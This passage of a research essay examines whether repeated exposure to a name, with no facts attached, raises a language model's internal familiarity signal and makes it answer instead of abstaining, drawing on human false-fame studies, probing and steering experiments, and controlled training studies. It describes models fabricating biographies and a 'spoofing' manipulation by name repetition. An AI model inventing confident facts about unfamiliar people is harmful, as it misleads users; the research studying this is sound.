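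This account predicts that people will draw different conclusions from the same ease depending on what they think caused it. Bernstein (2005) describes an experiment that made words familiar by showing a copy of the word, called a repetition prime, just before the test. Participants who were aware of the prime attributed the familiarity to it, while those who were unaware of it attributed the familiarity to the earlier training phase.

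Weisbuch and Mackie (2009), in *False fame, perceptual clarity, or persuasion?*, tested whether the ease created by repetition can affect only one judgement at a time. They showed 55 students a series of faces. For some students, they inserted another woman's photograph four times, for 23 milliseconds each, too briefly to notice. These students later rated the photograph as sharper than the others did (3.9 compared with 3.1 on a seven-point scale). Everyone also read a weak essay on road taxes with the photograph beside it. Among students who had not rated the photograph's sharpness, those with the hidden exposures thought the essay's arguments were stronger (3.3 compared with 2.4). Among students who had already rated its sharpness, the hidden exposures did not make the arguments seem stronger.

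On the attribution account, this would be because students who rated the photograph had already accounted for the ease and so did not credit it to the essay. But the groups were small, and the difference between 3.3 and 2.4 was not significant on its own (p = 0.08), although the overall interaction was.

People also judge sentences they have seen before as more valid than new ones, which is called the *illusory truth effect*. Researchers usually trace it to 1977 work by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino. The explanation is similar to that for spoofing, but spoofing repeats only a name, which makes no claim to believe. Whether a language model rates repeated claims as truer is therefore a separate question from whether repeating a name makes it answer.

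### Choosing to retrieve an answer that isn't there

A model's choice between answering and abstaining is closer to the human *feeling of knowing* than to a judgement of fame. The feeling of knowing is a person's judgement, before recalling an answer, that they could answer. Psychologists once thought that this feeling came from directly checking whether the answer was in memory. The main alternative explanation is *cue familiarity*, which is how familiar the words of the question are, whether or not the person knows the answer.

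Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, separated the two with arithmetic. They repeatedly showed people problems such as 23 × 27. Few people know the answers to such problems by heart, but they can learn them with practice. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, describe the procedure. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. If they chose to retrieve, they had 1.4 seconds to begin answering, which is too short to work out the product. If they chose to calculate, they had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals earned far more than correct calculations.

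The second experiment used 18 problems, half of them multiplications and half using an invented operation written as #. To work out 52 # 34, for example, one adds the tens digits (5 + 3) and the units digits (2 + 4), multiplies the two sums, triples the result, and keeps the last two digits, which gives 44. Occasionally the experimenters swapped the operation, so someone who had practised 52 # 34 would see 52 × 34 for the first time. Participants were just as likely to choose "retrieve" for the swapped problems as for the ones they had practised. Overall, how often people had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choice better than whether they knew the answer.

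This is the closest human precedent for spoofing. Exposure made the question look familiar, which led people to try to recall an answer they had never learned. Another possible explanation is that people saw 52 and 34, began to recall 44, and felt confident because an answer was coming to mind. If so, their decision to answer from memory depended on that wrong answer.

Schunn and colleagues tested this by repeating problems, mostly without answers. A quarter of the trials in their first experiment used special problems. On five of every seven appearances of a special problem, the screen went blank as soon as the participant chose "retrieve" or "calculate", and the experiment moved on. On those appearances, participants saw the problem again but had no chance to learn its answer.

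Participants still chose "retrieve" more often as the special problems recurred. Each additional appearance raised the odds of that choice by an estimated 14% or so, in a regression that held the number of answered trials constant. Participants knew the answers to about 10% of the special problems, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones.

A second analysis by Schunn and colleagues is less convincing. They matched the special and ordinary problems on total viewing time and found no difference in how often people chose "retrieve". But choosing without answering took about 0.6 seconds and a calculation took more than seven, so even for special problems, most of the viewing time came from the trials with answers.

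### A threshold model of the choice

Schunn and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the decision. Each problem has a strength B that increases whenever it appears and fades afterwards:

$$B = c \sum_i t_i^{-d}$$

Here t_i is the number of trials since the problem's ith appearance, and c and d are constants. When a problem comes up, its two numbers and its operator send activation to every stored problem that contains them. Each operator belongs to so many problems that it adds little to any one of them, which is why swapping × for # makes almost no difference. If A is the activation of the most active stored problem, the chance of choosing "retrieve" is

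$$P(\text{retrieve}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{A - T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the person's threshold and σ is 45 for everybody. With a threshold of 130, raising A from 85 to 175 would raise the chance of "retrieve" from 16% to 84%. This is the earlier rule for language models, F(e) > τ, with a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. The strength of the answer does not enter the formula.

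The model accounted for 85% of the variance in people's choices in the data from Reder and Ritter. When the researchers kept each person's threshold but shuffled that person's predictions across trials, the model still accounted for 54%. Much of the fit therefore comes from differences in how cautious people are, though familiarity adds a substantial amount.

The rewards probably kept the thresholds low. In the first experiment by Schunn and colleagues, a correct retrieval earned 50 points, a correct calculation earned 5, and a failed retrieval earned nothing. Since people got nearly 90% of their calculations right, choosing "retrieve" earned more on average whenever its chance of success was above about 9%. Kalai and colleagues criticise AI benchmarks for a similar incentive. Rewards can explain why people risked a failed retrieval, but not why they did so more often on problems they had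 seen more often.

### How well the effect holds up

In their second experiment, Schunn and colleagues tested whether the effect lasted a day. They trained 25 people on 16 problems and tested them the next day on swapped versions of those problems, mixed in with a new set of problems and some swapped versions of the new ones. People chose "retrieve" as often for the same-day swaps as for the problems they had practised that day, although they got only 3% of the swaps right, compared with 36% of the practised problems.

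The swaps from the day before had much less effect. People chose "retrieve" slightly more often for problems they had practised more, but the trend was far from significant. It approached significance (p < 0.06) only after the researchers removed seven people who almost always or almost never chose "retrieve".

The paper's main evidence for a lasting effect is a regression in which choosing "retrieve" for a problem on the first day predicted choosing it for the swapped version on the second, with a correlation of 0.71. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that this analysis pooled all 25 people and 16 problems. If so, much of the correlation could come from some people choosing "retrieve" more than others on both days. The evidence that the false fame effect lasts overnight is more convincing.

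The basic result has held up within a single session. In *Knowing we know before we know*, Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) repeated the arithmetic task while recording electrical activity from participants' scalps. As problems recurred, the 19 people in the main analysis chose "retrieve" more often and retrieved answers more accurately. So familiarity is normally a reasonable guide to knowledge, because people usually see a problem and its answer together. Scalp activity differed between successful retrievals and calculation trials within about 200 milliseconds of the problem appearing. The researchers interpret this early difference as a rapid check on fluency. But they had too few swapped problems to analyse, so the recordings do not separate familiarity from knowledge.

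Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested people's recall of word pairs, using the first word as the cue for the second. Rating the cue for pleasantness beforehand increased people's feeling of knowing but not their recall, while producing the second word themselves, instead of reading it, increased their recall but not their feeling of knowing. But in a third experiment, with general knowledge questions, showing people the answer beforehand also increased their feeling of knowing, so in some conditions the feeling may depend on the answer as well as the question.

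### Familiar subjects and available answers

In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) proposed that familiarity determines whether people search their memory, and that whatever they recall then adds to their feeling of knowing. This second influence, which they call accessibility, depends on how much comes to mind, whether or not any of it is right.

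To test this, they wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, and asked the same two questions about *The Legend of Joseph*, a much less familiar ballet. Most people can think of more composers than choreographers, so a question about the composer brings more candidates to mind. Forty students tried to answer and then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, where 25% meant a pure guess.

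Students' average estimate was 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. On the test they got about 28% right, close to chance, and did not do significantly better on the familiar subjects. They also volunteered more answers about familiar subjects, although three quarters of all volunteered answers were wrong. Because some of the extra answers were correct, the researchers reanalysed eight sets of questions that nobody had answered correctly, and the estimates followed the same pattern. Asking for something with many candidates, such as a composer, raised confidence mainly when the subject was familiar.

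If familiarity acts first, very quick judgements should depend almost entirely on it, but a second experiment did not support this prediction. Students decided in about two seconds whether to stake points on a question. They staked points on 60% of questions about familiar subjects and 22% of questions about unfamiliar ones, but the number of available candidates also affected these decisions. The evidence that both factors influence judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that familiarity acts first.

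Koriat had earlier asked people in Israel which US state Yale University is in. The university was familiar, but nobody knew the state. Even so, 42% gave an answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right one, but only 8% did. When he asked another group about the College of William and Mary, nobody offered an answer.

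This closely resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku crediting Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. The spread of nine states is also evidence for the fourth link, that answers are made up and not copied, because a shared misconception would have produced the same wrong state repeatedly. But Yale was familiar to these people from ordinary life, where its name comes with information about it. Neither this question nor the ballet experiment repeated a name without facts.

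Other experiments that Koriat and Levy-Sadot review did change the familiarity of questions that people could not answer. Participants took longer to say "don't know" and more often wrongly claimed to know the answer. This is probably the closest human result to a weakened abstention response in a language model.

### Two predictions for language models

The false fame experiments suggest that exposure should mislead a model more when it can't trace a name's familiarity to its source. A list of names in a prompt is available while the model answers, so the model could in principle attribute the familiarity of "Maren Oskeld" to the list. Training on the same list changes the model's parameters but usually leaves no reliable record of which page caused the change. A fair test of this difference would raise the familiarity signal to the same level by each route and then compare how often the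 model abstains. Comparing three hundred mentions in training with three hundred in a prompt would be unfair, because one mention in training may have a very different effect from one in a prompt.

A visible source may not be enough, however. Students who remembered the reading list avoided false fame only when they knew that everyone on it was nonfamous. Nothing in a list of exhibitors indicates that the model lacks information about them. The prediction is therefore strongest for prompts that make clear that the list is no reason to think the model knows anything about the names. It is unclear whether telling a model to ignore the list would help. The instruction to forget backfired in people, apparently because it made the list harder to recall, but text in a prompt remains available to the model.

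The second prediction, based on the arithmetic experiments, is that repeating the terms of a question should make a model more willing to answer it but no more accurate. For example, the training text might repeatedly mention Oskeld and the towns where various glass artists were born, but never her own birthplace. If models are like people in this respect, repeating her name should matter more than repeating "born", because Koriat and Levy-Sadot found that familiarity with the subject of a question mattered most. The effect should also be larger for questions with many plausible answers that are easy to come up with. This might partly explain why models are more willing to answer some questions than others about the same invented name.

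The analogy between people and models is weakest on mechanism, because a model does not find a repeated name easier to read in the way a person does. The nearest equivalent may be how predictable the name's tokens are, but Ferrando and colleagues found almost no relationship between that predictability and their known-name and unknown-name latents. Repetition could still raise a model's familiarity signal, but something other than ease of reading would have to cause the increase.

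The amount of repetition may also affect people and models differently. The false fame experiments generally used a single exposure, and more exposures might have made the name more familiar but also made its source easier to remember. Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, found that people recalled 6% of nonfamous names that appeared once in a list, 24% of those that appeared three times and 41% of those that appeared five times. Someone who remembers the list that well has a good chance of discounting the familiarity. Repetition in training may not give a model this safeguard. If it doesn't, the human results would understate the risk from a name that appears hundreds of times.

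## What the familiarity signal measures

Whether hundreds of mentions can make a model act as if it knows an entity depends on what raises the familiarity signal. The signal could track exposure to the name, how well known the entity is, or how many facts about it the model can recall. A bare list of names would raise the signal only in the first case. In ordinary text all three rise together, so a correlation between the signal and any one of them is weak evidence that the signal depends on that one.

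### Counting names in training text

The first studies measured accuracy without looking inside the model. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues found that models answer more accurately about popular entities, and Kandpal and colleagues linked accuracy to the training text. Brzezinka summarises this as a link with co-occurrence, meaning how often things appear together in the text. Co-occurrence is closer to a count of facts than a count of names. A page that names Maren Oskeld adds to it if the page also mentions her birthplace, but not if it only lists her name. This early work helps explain why models know more about famous people, but it does not show what a model does with a name it has often seen alone.

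Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to count how often a name appears in it. The full training text of the OLMo models is public, however, and Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of it for *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and places, and counted how often each entity appeared under its own name or an unambiguous alias. For each type they kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. They then repeatedly asked two OLMo models to choose the more popular of two entities and used the choices to rank them all.

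For the larger model, this ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the counts (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). The sample contains only names from the two ends of the range, which inflates the correlation. A model that separated rare names from common ones but ordered each group at random would score 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.51 for common names and 0.31 for rare ones. Rare names matter most for spoofing, since a famous name has little familiarity left to gain.

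Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow real-world popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. Their main results don't test this directly, because they correlate the name counts with the judgements and with the page views (0.76), but not the judgements with the page views. A model's stated opinion about popularity is also an output that need not come from the internal signal that affects abstention.

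### Ten bands of popularity

Brzezinka, whose steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B was described earlier, also measured the internal signal across a range of popularity. He collected the names of 300 each of real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and sorted each group into ten equal bands by how many people had viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages in a year. He added 60 invented names of each kind, with similar lengths in tokens, for a total of 1,440 names.

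Brzezinka gave twelve models a short question in Polish about each name, such as "Who is X?", and recorded their activations at the last token of the prompt. He trained probes to separate names in the three most popular bands from invented ones, then scored every name with a probe that had not been trained on it. The score measures how much a model's activations for a name resembled those for popular names rather than invented ones.

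The table shows the largest model from each of four families. The correlation is between the score and page views, among real entities only.

| Model | Separating real from invented names (AUROC) | Correlation with popularity | Correct answers in the most popular band | Answers about real entities that declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 68% | 0% |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 43% | 0% |
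| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 25% of those answered | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 16% | 0% |

Developers trained the Bielik and PLLuM models heavily on Polish. Across all their sizes, the correlation with popularity ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, while no Gemma-4 or Qwen3 model exceeded 0.11. Size explains little of this, since Qwen3 rose only from 0.08 to 0.11 between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Training on Polish seems to matter more. Two of the PLLuM models came from *continual pretraining*, which is further training of an existing model on new text. The correlation rose from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 for the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.10 for Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 for its PLLuM version.

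These two pairs come close to showing what extra exposure does, because the text changes while the architecture stays the same. But the extra text also contained facts, since Polish articles about a footballer give his clubs and goals as well as his name. A higher correlation also shows only that the scores moved closer to the order of popularity, not that any particular name's score went up.

Gemma-4 and Qwen3, by contrast, separate real names from invented ones fairly well but hardly distinguish a national celebrity from someone with a neglected Wikipedia page. The spelling of the names may partly explain this. A simple classifier given only the letters of each name, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.79. The probes did better in every model family, but they may partly be measuring whether a name looks well formed. Repeating a name would presumably not change that part of the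 score.

The wording of the question matters less. On an earlier set of names, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same entities, and vice versa. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their accuracy across six Bielik and Gemma-4 models. When the test names were also new to the probes, those trained on Bielik kept at least 98%, but those trained on the Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

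### Familiar names with wrong details

If the signal measures stored facts, it should be highest for names the model answers questions about correctly. An earlier experiment on four Bielik models gives reason to doubt this (Brzezinka, 2026, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*). Brzezinka compared 42 famous athletes with 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones, and did the same for cities, writers and musicians.

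Besides a probe, he used a measure that needs no training. Inside each layer, a set of neurons responds to the text, and the question is whether the activity is concentrated in a few of them or spread over many. If a_i is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total and the resulting concentration are

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The IPR (inverse participation ratio) is 1 when one neuron has all the activity and 1/N when N neurons share it equally. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the neurons' shares of activity and reported the measure and layer that best separated the groups. Searching for the best result produces high scores by luck, so he repeated the search with shuffled labels. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was about 0.70, which is a fairer baseline here than the usual 0.5.

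The concentration measures separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, and from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. They were worse at separating obscure real athletes from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82). The signal therefore reflects how well known an athlete is more than whether the athlete exists.

The models' accuracy did not follow the familiarity signal. Brzezinka had each model answer five times about each athlete and used a language model to grade the answers. Under the strict grading, the four models, from smallest to largest, got all five answers right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, although the signal was already close to its maximum in the smallest model. That model's errors were usually invented achievements for a real person, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

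In terms of the earlier sketch, F was high for these athletes and K was low for many details, though K was not zero. Under a more lenient grading, an answer passed if it gave the right identity and sport and invented no major achievement. Even the smallest model passed on at least three of five answers for 19 of the 42 athletes, so it had evidently learned who many of them were. Some answers also failed the strict grading only because they were cut off. A strong signal therefore doesn't require the model to know facts about an entity reliably, but it may still require the model to know a few.

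Within the famous group, Brzezinka looked for a measure that separated athletes the model answered correctly about from those it got wrong, but none did so consistently. The probe's scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 over the eight comparisons with enough data, and the highest came from only 9 wrong cases and 33 right ones. The small samples make it hard to rule out a weak relationship, but these results contrast sharply with the near-perfect detection of famous names.

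The models' behaviour hardly reflected this information. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, including the invented ones, two were refusals and one was hedged. As in the Gemma 2 experiments by Galeone and colleagues, unfamiliar names were detected well, but the models almost never abstained.

### Turning familiarity up and down

Gemma-4-12B was the only model Brzezinka studied that often declined to answer, so he used it to test whether the familiarity signal affects that decision. Using the same 126 athletes, he subtracted the average layer-30 activations for obscure and invented names from the average for famous names. He then added the resulting direction to the model's activations in 13 amounts and generated 5,040 answers.

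Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way eliminated abstention on the obscure and invented athletes, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies for them. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and mostly turned the output into nonsense, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

Brzezinka used a much smaller vector than the original steering experiments on Gemma 2, where the added vector was longer than the residual stream vector. He scaled his by the average size of the numbers in the residual stream, and his figures imply that a vector about 13% as long as the residual stream vector was enough to end abstention. The smaller size makes the result more relevant to spoofing, though he did not show that the change lies within the range real names produce. He also added the vector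 at every token, including those of the answer, whereas a familiar name changes the activations mainly at its own tokens and at later tokens that use information from them.

The experiment is strong evidence for the second link, that the signal can control abstention. It is weaker evidence about what the signal measures, because the direction mixes exposure with knowledge, as the difference of averages did in Che and Li's experiment.

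How often the model declines to answer depends on topic as well as familiarity. In the larger dataset, Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a learned caution about biographies. A made-up village might therefore need much less spoofing than a made-up person.

He also tested whether a familiarity score could work as a gate, with the model answering only when the score is high enough. For each model, he ranked 320 entities by a probe's score, started with the most familiar, and averaged the error rate over every possible stopping point. If familiarity were a good measure of knowledge, this average would be far below the error rate for answering everything. Averaged this way, the error rate fell from 84% to 70% for Bielik-11B, from 92% to 85% for PLLuM-12B, and from 98% to 92%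 for Qwen3-14B.

A familiarity gate therefore helps a little, but most errors remain. Checking whether five sampled answers agree in meaning worked about equally well on these three models but took much more compute. On Gemma-4-12B, the grader had marked most refusals as correct. When Brzezinka counted only the questions the model answered, about 90% of its answers were wrong and neither kind of gate helped.

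In Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the score still helped predict errors after controlling for page views and entity type. This makes it less likely that the score reflects only how often a name appeared in training, but page views are only a rough guide to that. The score could be predicting errors because it tracks actual exposure better than page views do.

### Recognition, fame and self-report

Websites that many people use but few name help separate popularity from exposure. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* introduces *NameRank*, the share of 36 models that can state a specific true fact about an entity beyond what the question gives away. A site that tracked US visa appointments, with a peak audience near a million, scored 0.39, and a popular site for reviewing university courses scored 0.14. Some programming tools with far smaller audiences scored higher. The paper's explanation is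 that users passed on what the sites did without writing their names. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that popularity raises NameRank only when it produces text containing the name.

Entities invented for the test, which serve as controls, score near zero. Invented people scored 0.02 or less. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the contents. Working researchers, by comparison, averaged 0.40.

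Some real people scored not far above the invented ones. The people listed as authors on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 averaged 0.09, and those on the DeepSeek-V3 report averaged 0.10. Like Maren Oskeld, many of them probably appear in a long list of names with little else written about them. Most models could not state a fact about them, so K was low. F is unknown, because NameRank gives zero to both an honest "unknown" and a confident invention. Anyone with access to an open model's activations could compare the familiarity signal for these names with the signal for invented ones. The comparison would need actual counts of how often each name appeared in the training data, because developers usually remove duplicate documents, so a list that many sites copied may have reached the model only once.

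The same project also asked models directly which of two entities they recognised better. The combined rankings had a correlation of about 0.83 with NameRank. But each model's own ranking tracked how widely the 36 models recognised a name (about 0.6) and had almost no relationship with its own record on the entities it knew. Including only entities a model knows reduces the variation, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, the result suggests that a model's claim to know somebody mostly reflects that person's fame.

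Familiarity ratings look more useful in a study of anonymous writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify who wrote a single text. Separately, they asked the models to rate their familiarity with a person from 0 to 3, given only the person's name or username. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the peer reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3.

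The ratings predicted success better than outside measures of exposure. For Reddit accounts, Claude Opus 5.5's rating separated the accounts the model could identify from the others with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how much the account had posted in the past year. For peer reviewers, the best outside measure was how often a name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in an open collection of training text. It correlated only 0.31 with Fable 5.2's success. Either the ratings reflect what the models know, or these outside measures are poor estimates of exposure.

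Opus 5.5 seems to recognise many Reddit usernames without having learned much about how those people write. It rated 385 of 565 accounts as familiar but identified only 166 of those 385 from real comments. In a follow-up, Desai and colleagues had the model write comments in the style of each account and then guess whose style it was. It recognised its own imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts it had identified earlier and 4% of the other 219, which makes it less likely that it had missed those 219 through bad luck.

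One model's ratings also predicted another model's success, which fits the finding that self-reports partly reflect an entity's general fame. The study can't show whether familiarity leads to fabrication, because the prompt told models to give their best answer even when unsure.

### Characters who never existed

Fictional characters are a useful case because their names can appear often in text without referring to real people. Sherlock Holmes, for example, appears in far more text than most people who have lived. The signal should group him with the invented names if it tracks existence, but with the famous ones if it tracks exposure or stored facts. Brzezinka's finding that obscure real athletes look much like invented ones makes it more likely that he would be grouped with the famous names.

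Sherlock Holmes can't be used to separate the effect of exposure from that of knowledge, because text about him is full of facts, such as his address, his violin and his doctor friend. Those facts are true within the stories, so a model that repeats them is not fabricating. A question about something the author left out is a better test. Arthur Conan Doyle never gives a date of birth for Mrs Hudson, Holmes's landlady, so a model could not learn one from the original stories. If it answers with a specific date, familiarity with her name may have led it to answer instead of saying it doesn't know.

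An experimenter can be sure that the original stories don't answer such questions, and that certainty is hard to get for a real person. But later writers and fans have filled many of the gaps, so a model could be copying a date from a sequel, and the experimenter would have to search the training text to rule this out. The model has also learned other things about Mrs Hudson, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had about Andrej Karpathy, so the test would show fabrication about a familiar character rather than the effect of a name the model has learned nothing else about.

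### When familiarity goes with fewer errors

Studies usually find that models make fewer errors about familiar things, even though familiarity may encourage made-up answers. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used RedPajama, another model with public training text. They split questions into runs of one to five tokens, called n-grams, and counted how often each appeared in the 1.3 trillion training tokens. On general knowledge questions, more frequent n-grams were associated with fewer wrong answers.

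The relationship was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The model's confidence in the words of its answer was a much better predictor. When the model could read the answer in a passage, the frequency of the question's wording made no measurable difference. The easiest explanation is that frequency reflects what the model knows. Frequent wording suggests that the training text discussed the topic and probably included the answer, but remembered facts matter less when a passage supplies it.

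Fame did not mislead models in a more direct test either. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one added fact, which ruled one of them out. Models had to choose between the two names. They did not make more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, judged by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, as they should have if they simply preferred familiar names.

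The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning chose wrongly 17% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% otherwise. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the figures were 8% and 14%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a raw preference for famous names does not explain the errors. They suspect that strong associations between particular people and particular fields or awards do.

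The design of the questions could also explain the result. The added fact rules out the wrong scientist, and a model is more likely to know that fact if the scientist is famous. The familiar name may still have had some pull, but too little to outweigh the relevant facts the model knew. The models also couldn't decline to answer, so the test can't detect an effect on abstention. Hu and colleagues exclude both abstention and open-ended fabrication from their conclusions.

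*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning about documents, does include abstention. It uses 100 Wikipedia introductions on well-known subjects, plus ten copies of each in which invented names, dates and numbers replace the real ones. Some questions ask for information the document does not contain, and the right response is to say so. If familiar names encourage unsupported answers, models should have correctly declined to answer more often on the invented versions than on the originals.

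There was no clear pattern across the nine models in how invented names affected correct refusals to answer. On the reasoning questions, one version of OLMo 3 7B declined correctly 4.2 percentage points more often with invented names, and Gemma-4-26B did so 2.3 points more often. Another version of OLMo 3 7B declined correctly 5.5 points less often. Most of the rest showed no reliable change. Familiar names did help when the document contained the answer. Reasoning accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points in all nine models when the names were invented and the answer changed with them.

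This is the most direct evidence here against a large effect of familiarity on abstention, because the questions allowed models to decline and the real and invented versions had the same structure. However, it applies to a situation where the model was given a document and could see that the information was missing. A bare question about Maren Oskeld comes with no document to check. The model had probably also memorized some of the missing facts about the real subjects, so an answer that Tighidet and colleagues counted as a failure to decline could have been true.

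None of these results rules out spoofing, because a familiarity gate can produce the same pattern. Suppose that a model answers whenever it has seen a name more than 50 times, that one mention in a hundred includes the person's birthplace, and that after m such mentions it recalls the birthplace with probability m/(m + 10). If n is the number of times it has seen the name, then m = n/100 and

$$\text{fabrication rate} = \begin{cases} 0 & n \leq 50 \\[4pt] \dfrac{10}{m+10} & n > 50. \end{cases}$$

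When a name has 20 mentions, the model abstains. At 100 mentions, it answers and is wrong 91% of the time. The error rate then falls to 50% at 1,000 mentions and 9% at 10,000. Every fabricated answer depended on the name being familiar enough for the model to answer. Anyone who studied only names with 100 to 10,000 mentions would miss this and conclude that exposure protects against fabrication.

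The numbers are invented, so they show only that the two findings are compatible. If real models behave the same way, fabrication should peak among names with moderate exposure, but only in models that abstain on rare names. RedPajama's answers would not reveal this rise because Zhang and colleagues did not score abstention separately, and the choice between two scientists would not reveal it because Hu and colleagues did not allow abstention. Even a clear peak in natural data would leave some doubt about whether familiarity caused it, since names with 100 mentions differ from names with 20 in many other ways. Experiments that vary the number of mentions while controlling the facts that come with them avoid this problem.

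## Repeating names and facts during training

Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Such a test would train a model on invented names without the facts it is later asked for, then measure both the familiarity signal and abstention. Researchers have varied exposure during training in other ways, which can show causation, unlike comparisons of famous and obscure people. But they have mostly repeated names together with facts, or measured something other than abstention.

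Some of the materials for the direct test exist. The 12 models in *LMEnt* (2025) come with pretraining text that marks every mention of an entity, so an experimenter could look for names that appear often with little said about them. The small models in *It's All Training* (2026) learned only from text that their developers generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, with each passage expanded a hundredfold. About a fifth of the queries in that text call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model that saw only confident answers would learn to answer everything. These models therefore abstain some of the time, and their developers know exactly what text they saw. Adding bare lists of invented names to that text, then checking whether the models abstain less, would come close to the direct test.

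The control group of names that never appear in training would be important, because without it, false recognition could be mistaken for an effect of exposure. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of the invented control names as those of specific people.

### Changing the company a name keeps

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, ran a tightly controlled exposure experiment on fictional people to explain errors like this one. A model is asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. Both men recorded for the label, and the training text may connect it with Clapton more often.

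Their account extends the framework of Hu and colleagues, who had models choose between two similar scientists. A question activates competing associations, or "keys", and the stronger one determines the answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{right answer})}{P(\text{wrong answer})} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

Here k_r and k_w are the keys that lead to the right and wrong answers, π(k) is how common a key was in pretraining, and the second ratio compares how strongly the question's wording x is associated with each key. The formula assumes that the model has the relevant knowledge and that its associations follow the frequencies in its training text.

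To test the first ratio, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Some sentences connected the person with an institution B, some with an institution F, and the rest gave a neutral fact. A dose d between 0 and 1 set the imbalance. Each person appeared twice with one institution and 2 + 26d times with the other, and the two members of a pair had opposite schedules:

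| Dose | Person | Sentences with B | Sentences with F | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right answer | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| 0 | Wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| 1 | Right answer | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| 1 | Wrong answer | 28 | 2 | 10 |

The mirroring cancels any general preference for one institution. For each dose, the researchers reloaded the original model and trained its last four layers on two passes through the 4,000 sentences. They did this for three models of about three billion parameters each, with three random seeds per model.

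The test prompt gave short biographies of both people and asked which person matched one fact but not another. Only one person qualified. Both biographies also mentioned the same institution, either B or F, so the institution did not help identify the right person. The researchers compared the average log-probability per token of the two names. Let m be the wrong name's value minus the right name's. They measured the effect of training as m with B in the prompt minus m with F in the prompt.

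| Model | Effect at dose 0 | Effect at dose 1 | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope was positive for every model and every seed. At full dose, switching the institution from F to B multiplied the wrong name's probability relative to the right one by about 1.8 per token in Ministral and by 1.07 in Llama. So repetition in training can push a model towards an answer even when the prompt contains everything needed to reject it, though the size of the effect varies about tenfold between similar models. These figures measure the model's preference between the two names, which could shift towards the wrong name without changing any answer from right to wrong.

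This is good causal evidence about associations but weak evidence about familiarity. Every name appeared in 40 sentences at every dose, so exposure to the names did not vary. The model had to rank two names, which doesn't require recognising either, and it could not abstain. The repeated sentences also taught it where each person belonged.

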